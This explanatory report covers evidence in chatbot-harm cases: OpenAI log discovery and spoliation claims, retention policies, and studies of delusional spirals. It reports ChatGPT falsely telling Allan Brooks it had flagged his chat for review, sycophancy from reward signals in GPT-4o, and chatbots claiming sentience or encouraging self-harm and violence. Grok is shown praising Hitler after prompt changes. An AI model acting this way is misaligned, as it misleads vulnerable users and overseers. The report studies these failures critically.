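OpenAI had argued that "99.99%" of the chats were irrelevant, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. That would leave about 2,000 relevant chats. Wang reasoned that chats without news content could also matter, since OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT in general. She considered privacy adequately protected by the smaller sample, the removal of personal information, and a court order limiting what the publishers could do with the chats. Stein added that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people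 whose calls are secretly recorded.

The rejected search would be a particularly bad way to investigate a death. A company that searched Mara's account for "suicide" and handed over only the matches would miss "I'm going to see my brother tonight." Her lawyer also couldn't try other words. A family should ask for the whole account over a defined period.

A random sample is not much use to a family either. If OpenAI had 20 billion chats, a sample of 20 million would include one in a thousand. A user with 300 chats would have about a 26% chance of having at least one in the sample (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), but the chance that the sample included a particular chat would be only 0.1%. The 26% chance also explains why users objected, since the publishers' lawyers would have the sample.

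In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted text, so they are better evidence of how ChatGPT behaved without the filter. Similarly, chats from after a safety update are weak evidence of how a model treated suicidal users before the update.

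### Did OpenAI destroy evidence?

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that someone had a duty to keep. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge asks whether a party should have preserved an electronic record, whether it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and whether anything can replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The harshest measures, such as telling jurors to presume that the missing records were unfavourable, require proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the records. Under another part of Rule 37, a judge can also punish a party for disobeying an order.

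The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked for sanctions on both grounds on 9 July 2026. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the *Times* sued, and kept deleting chats after Wang's order. By their account, OpenAI had to replace more than a million chats in the sample of 20 million because it had erased the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". The publishers put the total at 10% of the sample, though their figures add up to closer to 9%.

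The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs would have shown ChatGPT reproducing their work on a large scale. They also accuse OpenAI of falsely saying it couldn't search its logs. According to the motion, OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified chats by June 2023 and had tools to search them.

The claim that OpenAI disobeyed the order depends heavily on testimony from Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's designated witness. The publishers summarise his testimony as an admission that OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be hard, and did nothing. Outsiders cannot check that summary because most of his words are blacked out in the public copy of the motion. In May 2025, OpenAI had told Wang that it was "taking the steps it can to comply". At a hearing in February 2026, she described compliance as "an ongoing issue".

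OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. OpenAI's own timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, listed no ruling on the motion as of 25 November 2026. OpenAI would probably have listed a ruling in its favor. Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that the judge had also yet to decide whether the case needs a trial.

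In the motion, the publishers say OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. They say it has compressed logs at least 24 times, tens of billions in total. Compression doesn't destroy a log, but it can make it hard to find. Monaco declared in August 2025 that he knew of no earlier effort to pull individual records from the main offline store. A family may therefore be able to open an old chat in the user's account while OpenAI struggles to retrieve the technical log behind it.

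OpenAI told the publishers in March 2025 that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs, and none about its classifiers. This lack of documentation would be a serious obstacle for the Raines, whose complaint relies partly on classifier scores.

### What the companies keep now

The table covers personal accounts. Its sources are OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and, for Google's Gemini, a March 2025 version of Google's privacy notice and ConductAtlas' *Three-Year Conversation Retention Period*, which tracked the notice in April 2026.

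| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; up to three years |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Leaves the account, but see human review below |
| Temporary chat, or history switched off | Up to 30 days | No separate period listed | 72 hours with history off |
| Flagged chat | Longer if security requires it; no fixed period | Messages up to two years, classifier scores up to seven | No separate period listed |
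| Human review | No separate period listed | No separate period listed | Up to three years, even after deletion |
| Other copies | De-identified chats no longer tied to the account | Up to five years for training, if the user allows it, and for feedback | – |

All three companies may keep data longer to meet legal obligations. Google separates human-reviewed chats from the user's account, so it may still have a chat but be unable to tell a family which one it is. Terms.Law, a legal information site, lists the three-year rule among the limits on deletion in 2026.

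It is harder to tell what Character.AI keeps. In October 2024, Jerry Ruoti announced that Sewell Setzer had edited some replies, so the company evidently still had a record of edits that were at least eight months old. But Setzer's account was still open, so Ruoti's statement doesn't show what happens to deleted chats. A family should ask the company which retention period applied on the day the user deleted the chat.

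Business customers have more choice over how long their data is kept. Organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise set their own retention periods. When a company builds a product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI normally keeps a log for 30 days, or keeps none under zero data retention. If a companion app is one of these products, its maker could have the only copy of a chat.

Anthropic briefly tried to narrow this option. In June 2026, it began keeping messages to its most capable models for 30 days to check for misuse, on every platform that offered those models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that it dropped the requirement less than three months later, after business customers objected.

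### A letter that arrives ten weeks later

In a hypothetical case, Tom deletes a long chat with a chatbot on 1 March and kills himself that night. His sister learns in April that he had been confiding in the chatbot. The family's lawyer writes to the company on 10 May, ten weeks after the deletion.

If Tom used ChatGPT, the chat was due for permanent deletion by 31 March, 40 days before the letter. A memory taken from the chat or a file he had saved separately might survive. OpenAI might also have kept the chat for security reasons, for example if its staff had investigated the account. Otherwise the lawyer will have to rely on Tom's other chats and his devices. A temporary chat would be gone too, though it could have drawn on memories that are still in the account.

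The ordinary copy of a Claude chat would have disappeared on the same schedule. But if the company's software flagged the chat as breaking Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic may keep the messages for two years. Tom may not have broken any rule by describing his despair, so the family can't count on the messages being kept that long. From the third year to the seventh, only the classifier score might remain, and nobody could check it against his words.

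With Gemini, the result depends mainly on whether a human reviewer had already looked at the chat. If so, Google may have it until roughly 2029, assuming Tom died in 2026, but without his name attached. Google's general deletion policy also allows encrypted backups to last up to six months. The lawyer should mention backups, although courts don't always make a company search them.

The lawyer would need to know Character.AI's deletion period before drawing any conclusion. If Tom used a companion app that ran on another company's model with zero data retention, the model's provider would have no records, and the app's maker would be the only company worth asking.

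If Tom had not deleted the chat, it would probably still be in his account on 10 May. Relatives should therefore avoid closing the account or tidying it up, even if that feels natural.

The lawyer could have written to the company before the family decided to sue. A letter on 22 March, three weeks after Tom's death, would have arrived before the 30 days ran out. Such a letter should give Tom's email address, username and date of death, and ask the company to stop all automatic deletion for the account. It should also name records that a standard hold could miss, such as earlier versions of memory, classifier scores and reviewers' notes.

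The company may have to act before any letter arrives, because a police request for records or a newspaper's call about the death could trigger a legal hold. To comply, it needs software that can suspend deletion for one user. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that pause deletion by user, region or product. OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it could not preserve only the chats that mentioned the publishers' content, but finding one named person's account is much easier.

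If the company did nothing after a letter on 22 March, a judge could consider sanctions. If it erased the chat on schedule before anyone there knew of Tom's death, the family's spoliation claim would be weak. The family might still argue that 30 days was unreasonably short for a company that knew its users confided suicidal plans.

### What redaction removes

De-identification removes or masks details that could reveal who a person is. Redaction means blacking out part of a document for any reason. Either can leave a log useful for answering some questions but not others.

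OpenAI produced the 20-million-log sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang mentioned a figure of 15.4 million logs, which would mean about 1,200 redactions per log on average. OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust", but Wang called the data "unusable". The company supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before fact-gathering ended. The News Plaintiffs complain that it still hides some of their names and web domains, which they needed for their searches.

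The publishers mainly want to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and they don't need to know who asked. In a death case, names and dates are often central. Suppose Tom wrote, "I told Dr Patel on Tuesday and she never called back." A redaction tool might turn this into "I told [name] on [date] and she never called back." A reader could no longer tell that he had sought medical help, or whether he did so before or after a dangerous reply.

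Separating a chat from its account does more damage, because an investigator would lose the user's other chats, stated age and any record of earlier warnings, and could not reconstruct which memories the model received. Replacing each name with a consistent code would preserve more. A reader can follow the story if "Person 4" is always the same doctor, and the court can keep the list that matches codes to names.

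De-identification also offers limited protection, because a long personal conversation may identify someone even if it doesn't include their name. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million search queries with users' names replaced by numbers. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one of the users, a woman in Georgia, from her searches.

### How long should companies keep chats?

Chats are among the most intimate records a company can have. People describe illnesses, affairs and crimes in them, and often include other people's secrets. If someone uses a chatbot every day and deletes each chat the same evening, a 30-day limit on keeping deleted chats means a thief who breaks in can take at most about a month of conversations. Without the limit, the thief could take years of them. OpenAI says it is a target for criminal groups and state-sponsored intelligence services.

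Governments and private litigants can also get whatever a company keeps. After Judge Corley's ruling in the Tumbler Ridge cases, users can't count on the Stored Communications Act to protect their chats from a subpoena, so deletion may be the most reliable protection they have. European data protection law also favors deletion. It requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary and gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for legal claims. The law doesn't apply to the dead, but it protects living people they mentioned.

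OpenAI's privacy argument is less convincing because the company saves ordinary chats indefinitely by default. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the lecturer Ryan Kriger argues that if OpenAI "really cared about privacy", it would not collect all this data. Keeping deleted chats for only a short time protects the privacy of users who delete their chats, but not of those who don't. It also benefits the company, since the deleted chats may include evidence that would embarrass it.

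The best argument for keeping deleted chats longer is that families take time to discover them. In Florida and California, a family generally has two years to sue over a wrongful death, while a deleted chat may last 30 days. Megan Garcia needed about two months to investigate her son's accounts, and she sued almost eight months after he died. The Raines sued more than four months after their son died. Longer retention can also help a company, for example if the missing chat clearly urged the user to call a crisis line. Companies mostly choose retention periods themselves, apart from specific duties such as the logging rules in the EU's AI Act, though researchers have proposed minimums.

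A hold on one account is the easiest compromise to defend. It affects very few people, and a death certificate or police report could trigger it instead of a lawsuit. But it would not have helped in Tom's case, because the family did not know what to ask for until the chat was gone.

Sealed storage would solve that problem by keeping deleted chats where ordinary staff cannot read them. OpenAI's store of data from 2025 shows that this is technically possible. The drawback is that the users whose chats were stored had often deleted them so that no copy would exist. A sealed archive of every deleted chat would also be an attractive target, and courts could order it opened for reasons unrelated to anyone's safety.

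In November 2025, OpenAI announced plans to encrypt messages so that even it could not read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and a small team would see only the most serious cases. If OpenAI keeps no readable copy of the rest, a family with the user's unlocked phone may have better evidence than OpenAI.

Keeping only flagged chats affects fewer people than a general archive, but the surviving evidence then depends on the classifier. Harmful chats that the classifier missed would be deleted first, although an investigator would most want to see those. Adam Raine's last photograph scored 0% for self-harm, so a rule that kept only flagged messages could have erased it.

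A better rule would apply to the account instead of the message. After a serious self-harm alert, the company could keep the user's deleted chats sealed for a year instead of 30 days, and open them only with a court's permission after a death or grave injury. If OpenAI's systems had flagged even a few of Adam's earlier messages, this would have preserved the photograph as well. The company would have to tell users about the rule in advance, and some of them would then be less willing to confide in the chatbot.

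## The Brooks transcript: how researchers analyse very long conversations

An investigator who gets a complete chat history may find it too long to read closely. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lives outside Toronto, spent about 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 talking with ChatGPT. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reports that he came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. Brooks had no history of mental illness. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) recounts that the trouble began when he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. The transcript runs to more than a million words, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

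Brooks eventually realised, with some help from Google's Gemini, that the discovery was false. He gave the transcript to *The New York Times* and to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, so researchers could study it without going to court. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks is now suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT caused his delusion and destroyed his reputation.

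### What Adler measured

Adler's analysis, published in October 2025, used classifiers that OpenAI and researchers at MIT had released that March. Each classifier prompts a language model with a message, some earlier messages and a written question, such as whether a reply uses a pet name for the user. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's replies showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

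If Adler drew the 200 messages at random, sampling error would be about five percentage points either way. The classifiers' mistakes could matter more. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) introduced the classifiers in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* and checked the first set against a small number of internal examples. They intended the classifiers to describe broad patterns and did not expect high precision on individual conversations. They also warn of false positives in long conversations, because a single flagged message marks the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages, a harmless conversation of 300 messages would have a 95% chance of being marked. Adler avoided that problem by counting individual messages.

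His percentages are still hard to interpret without a baseline. ChatGPT may also agree constantly with someone whose mathematics is correct, or who wants help with a cover letter. If the classifier flagged 60% of ordinary replies for unwavering agreement, his figure of 85% would be much less striking than if it flagged 5%. Baselines can also vary a lot. Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. But Adler also studied the chats in full, so his conclusions don't depend on the classifiers alone.

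Adler argues that OpenAI had the tools to notice what was happening but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system. Zeff reports that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on ChatGPT at the time. Adler's results, like the scores in the Raine complaint, therefore don't show that anyone at OpenAI saw a warning.

### ChatGPT's false reports about itself

After Brooks realised that the discovery was false, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and later said that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT answered that phrases such as "I've been manipulated" automatically triggered a critical moderation flag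 (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*).

ChatGPT could not start a human review or check whether an automatic system had flagged the chat. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added such a feature. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. A spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that OpenAI had since improved its responses to people in distress.

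A model's account of its own actions is not evidence that it took them. The model generates a sentence about escalation the same way it generates any other, and a promise to escalate is a likely reply to an upset customer. The sentence describes a real action only if the service gave the model a tool for filing reports and the model used it. In that case, an investigator should be able to find a log entry for the tool call and a case in a review queue.

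If a user accuses a chatbot of manipulating him and it agrees, the admission is no more reliable than its earlier denials, since both may follow from what the user wrote. Researchers should also check the logs before relying on a chatbot's claims about which model it is, what it remembers or why it gave an answer.

False claims like these still matter in an investigation because they show what ChatGPT told Brooks, and someone who believes that a safety team is already reviewing his case may stop looking for help. But they don't prove that OpenAI knew anything. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, where much depends on what employees knew, a lawyer could make a serious mistake by treating such a message as proof of a review.

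Brooks' own messages to OpenAI's support team are much better evidence of what the company knew. He described the psychological harm and included excerpts from the chats. After several automated messages he reached a person, but according to Adler the responses were mostly generic or irrelevant. One explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. OpenAI should have dated copies of this correspondence, which would show whether anyone passed the case to its safety staff.

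### Coding 391,562 messages

One transcript can't show how typical Brooks' experience was. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers found participants through a survey, journalists and a support group called the Human Line Project. Brooks himself helped put the researchers in touch with people. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

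The researchers coded the messages, which means that they attached labels to them according to written rules. The method has five main steps, although in practice they overlap:

1. **Define the codes.** Team members read samples of the chats and started with 53 codes, which they reduced to 28. Each has a description, with examples of messages that fit and messages that don't. The code for violent thoughts, for instance, excludes fiction, video games and intentions that the user had only in the past.
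2. **Label a sample by hand.** For each code, the team took ten messages that the automated coder had flagged and ten random ones, or 560 in total. Three people labelled each message without seeing the automated result.
3. **Measure the automated coder's errors.** The coder was a Gemini model that read each message with the three before it and gave a score from 0 to 10. Most codes required a score of at least 7, and the most sensitive ones required 9. The team compared the results with the majority view of the human raters.
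4. **Run the coder on the rest.** This gives every message a yes or no for each code that applies to its author, whether user or chatbot.
5. **Plot the codes over time.** Moore and colleagues looked at which codes tended to follow one another and how long conversations continued after each code appeared. An investigator with one person's chats could plot the share of messages with a given code each day.

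The last step requires good records. Eight of the 19 logs were PDF or Word files with no usable message times. ChatGPT's export keeps the times, but it stores a conversation as a tree, with a new branch whenever the user regenerates a reply or edits an earlier message. The researchers followed one branch and left out the others, along with hidden messages that could have influenced the replies. Their results are therefore closer to a description of the transcript than of the full context the model received.

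The automated coder agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of the 560 messages. Some agreement would happen by chance. The coder answered yes for 53% of the messages and the humans for 34%, so two coders answering at random at those rates would agree about 49% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the coder closes:

(0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

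A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human raters reached only 0.613 among themselves on a similar measure, so part of the difficulty is that the codes leave room for judgement.

The test was also unusually rich in flagged messages, since the team had chosen half of them for that reason. In the 280 random messages, the coder flagged 49, and the human majority agreed with only 19 of those flags. The humans found 25 matches altogether, so the coder's raw count was about twice theirs. Its reliability also varied greatly from one code to another:

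| Code | Flags in the test | Flags the human majority accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 14 | 13 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 10 | 8 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 14 | 5 |
| Chatbot facilitates self-harm | 10 | 3 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 10 | 3 |

The code for misrepresented abilities should catch ChatGPT's claim to have escalated Brooks' chat. The coder's kappa for this code is 0.08 in the paper's text and 0.25 in a table, both of which are poor. The low agreement is unsurprising because a reader can't tell from a message alone whether the chatbot has a reporting tool, and Adler had to ask OpenAI.

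### What the study found

The chatbots flattered users or agreed with them too readily (sycophancy) in more than 70% of their messages. They claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. When Moore and colleagues pool all the messages, heavy users have more influence on the percentages, since one participant supplied 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total. For their chart of broad categories, the researchers averaged across participants instead.

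Two researchers read every message that the coder had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They kept 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent ones. Their review removed false alarms but couldn't find messages the coder had missed, so the true numbers may be higher.

After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. (One passage gives 17% for that last figure.)

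The 33.3% needs particular care because it also depends on automated labels for the chatbot's replies, while the human review covered the users' messages. The raters had accepted only three of ten flags for facilitating violence. A flag is more likely to be correct when it follows a violent message, but the figure could still be very inaccurate. Anyone who wants to use it in court should check all the replies, which one person could do in an afternoon because there are only 82 messages to start from.

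### A 5% error in 10,000 messages

Suppose an automated coder finds 90% of the messages that contain some behaviour and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. The table gives its expected results for 10,000 messages, depending on how common the behaviour really is.

| Messages that contain the behaviour | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |
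| 8,000 | 7,200 | 100 | 7,300 |

The coder does fairly well with the common behaviour. For the rare one, it flags almost 11 times as many messages as it should, and 92% of its flags are wrong. A lawyer who said that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm 543 times would be badly mistaken, even though the coder classified roughly 95% of all messages correctly.

False flags can also hide a change over time. Suppose 5 of the 50 messages came in the first half of the transcript and 45 in the second. The coder would flag about 254 messages in the first half and 288 in the second, so a ninefold increase would look like a rise of 13%.

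An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total by subtracting the false flags expected if none of the messages contained the behaviour, then dividing by the difference between the two rates:

(543 − 500) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 51

This formula is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the real false positive rate were 4.5%, the coder would flag about 493 messages, and the formula would give an estimate of minus eight messages with the behaviour. To measure a 5% rate to within half a percentage point, the analyst would need to hand-label about 7,300 messages that don't contain the behaviour, which is most of the transcript. For rare and serious behaviours, it is much easier to use the coder as a filter and have people read everything it flags, as Moore and colleagues did for suicidal and violent thoughts. The readers should also check a random sample of the unflagged messages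 to estimate how many the coder missed.

### Why a pattern does not establish a cause

The 19 users do not represent chatbot users in general. They or their relatives shared the logs because they believed a chatbot had done harm, and the researchers then excluded logs with no sign of delusions. Because the logs were selected this way, the study can't estimate how often chatbot use leads to delusions.

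The study also has no comparison group. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. But the participants received about 11,000 chatbot messages each on average, and something that appears in one reply in a thousand would almost certainly appear at least once in a history of that length. If 90% of equally heavy users who came to no harm had also seen a chatbot claim to be sentient, such claims would do little to explain why these 19 people became delusional.

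The order of events in a conversation is only limited evidence of what caused what. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, but users already attached to the chatbot would be likely both to write such messages and to stay longer.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, used the same 19 people's logs to study who was influencing whom. It used a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades as the conversation continues. Users' messages had a strong immediate effect on the chatbots, but this effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbots' effect on users was weaker but lasted somewhat longer. The largest accumulated effect was that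 of the chatbots' earlier messages on their own later ones, which is plausible because a chatbot's previous replies are usually part of its context.

A version of the model without any influence from chatbot to user fitted the data much worse. Mehta and colleagues take this as support for a feedback loop, but they are cautious about calling it causal. They use a form of Granger causality, which tests whether one series of events helps predict another better than the second series' own history does alone. Something outside the chat could still drive both the user's and the chatbot's messages. If a user stops sleeping, for example, his messages may become more delusional over several days, and the chatbot may echo each stage.

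Labelling errors make this problem worse. About a third of the automated flags for delusion in users' messages were wrong when checked against human ratings. The chatbot's replies may contain clues to the user's state of mind that those labels missed. They would then help predict his next message even if they had no effect on him.

Brooks broke free of the delusion after Gemini gave him a different answer from ChatGPT's. This suggests that a more sceptical ChatGPT might have stopped the delusion earlier, although he may have turned to Gemini because he had already begun to doubt ChatGPT.

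### Evidence that would come closer

Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to randomly assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions or one that challenges them, but milder experiments are possible. Phang and colleagues report a trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days, including some with a more engaging personality. The effects on well-being depended on how people felt at the start and how much they used ChatGPT. Random assignment makes such results much stronger evidence of cause than any set of volunteered logs.

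A trial of that size is still too small to study rare harms. Santa Clara University quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, fewer than one of the 981 participants, on average, would show them in any given week.

Researchers can also keep the user constant and change the chatbot. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more restrained. A team at the MIT Media Lab simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 publicly reported cases. Such tests can isolate a difference between chatbots, but a simulated user can't become ill, so they don't show how the replies would affect a person.

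The companies probably hold the most useful data. A company could compare users who later reported harm with unharmed users who had similar histories and spent as much time chatting. It could also compare users just before and after a change to the model, such as a sycophantic update, because everyone receives the change regardless of their state of mind. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Without those cases, outsiders will keep studying only the conversations that ended badly.

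When studying one person, the best additional evidence is probably outside the chat. Dated texts to friends, medical records and work emails could show whether Brooks held any of these beliefs before ChatGPT praised them, and whether he was sleeping normally when they took hold. An investigator could compare those dates with the coded messages. If the first signs of delusion came before the flattery, it would be much harder to argue that ChatGPT started the delusions, though it might still have made them worse.

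## GPT-4o and Grok: companies investigating their own chatbots

The Brooks transcript shows how often ChatGPT agreed with him, but not why. The cause may lie in training or in the system prompt, and usually only the company can examine either. In 2025, two companies published accounts of their own investigations. OpenAI explained how an update had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained why in May its chatbot Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and why in July it had praised Hitler.

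### The update that felt "slightly" off

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

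The fault came from the last stage of training, in which the model writes replies, "reward signals" score them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

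Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the signal from users' clicks gives them 4 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If it counts for only 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6, and training makes flattery more common even though nobody asked for it.

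OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who received the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company released the model because users seemed to like it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

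The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used ChatGPT. A model that had learned to please users would do well on these measures.

OpenAI can be fairly sure that the update caused the change in behaviour, because the change appeared with the new model, but it has much weaker evidence about which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer post three days later, the company gave an "early assessment" that each of several changes may have contributed. It added that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. To separate the effects of just three changes, OpenAI would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and neither post mentions such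 an experiment.

People outside the company had little information. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to a change in the system prompt that may have caused the behaviour. The only prompt change in OpenAI's account of those days was made on Sunday night, as part of the fix. If people had noticed that change, they had mistaken the fix for the cause, which is easy to do without a dated history. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that takes its title from OpenAI's, compared the longer account to a good post-mortem of a service outage, having called the earlier one "relatively thin".

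The dates also help establish whether the update could have been involved in other cases. Adam Raine died on 11 April, 13 days before the release began, so he could have received replies from the updated model only if his account was in the A/B test, which OpenAI's posts do not date. Allan Brooks' conversations took place in May, after the rollback, so the replies that Adler analysed did not come from the withdrawn model. ChatGPT could evidently still be very sycophantic without that update.

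### Grok's added instructions

Grok answers questions publicly on X, Musk's social network, when users tag it. In February 2025, according to PolitiFact, users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok to keep it from naming Musk in answers about people who spread misinformation. In May it began mentioning "white genocide" unprompted.

xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat quotes, was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. PST on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. California was on daylight time by then, so if xAI meant PST literally, local clocks showed 4:15. An hour's uncertainty could matter to anyone trying to match a particular reply to a particular prompt. xAI's account of what happened also gives no end time, so it doesn't show how many hours the instruction was live. Around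 the same time Grok questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review each change. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company also promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and stronger checks on employees' changes. Whoever made the May change had bypassed the existing review process.

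The July failure came instead from an update to the code that prepares Grok's input. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the update began adding a set of old instructions. They were live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot on X the following afternoon, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In that time Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

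To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. It concluded that three of the added lines had led Grok to go along with extremist posts in a thread when it should have refused. One line described Grok as not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

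Ablations are better evidence of cause than anything in OpenAI's posts, partly because an engineer can delete a line from a prompt and test again within minutes, whereas removing a change from training means training the model again. But xAI published only its conclusions, not how many extremist replies Grok gave with and without each line. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which doesn't fit well with the idea that Grok was echoing users. The line about offending people might explain those replies.

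xAI also explained little about the model itself. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to the system prompt doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, the prompt triggered the behaviour, but xAI's training had left the model unusually easy to trigger. In a statement on 9 July, which CBS News quotes, xAI had referred to places "where training could be improved", but its apology two days later focused on the code.

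Outsiders could now test xAI's new openness about prompts. On 10 July, Willison read the published prompts and guessed that the problem came from two instructions. One told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and the other told it not to avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. After xAI named different lines, Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people did not appear in the published prompt history.

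He recommended that xAI automatically publish new prompts when it deploys them, because the company was updating the published prompts by hand. That would help, but it might not have been enough in July. The old instructions came from code that altered the input, so the published prompts could have been up to date and still omitted them.

Days later, xAI found a separate problem caused by Grok's web searches. When someone asked its new model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model didn't have one, so it would search online and find the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The answer depended on what other people had posted that week, so an investigator trying to explain it afterwards would need a saved copy of the search results as well as the prompt.

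### Rebuilding the context of an old reply

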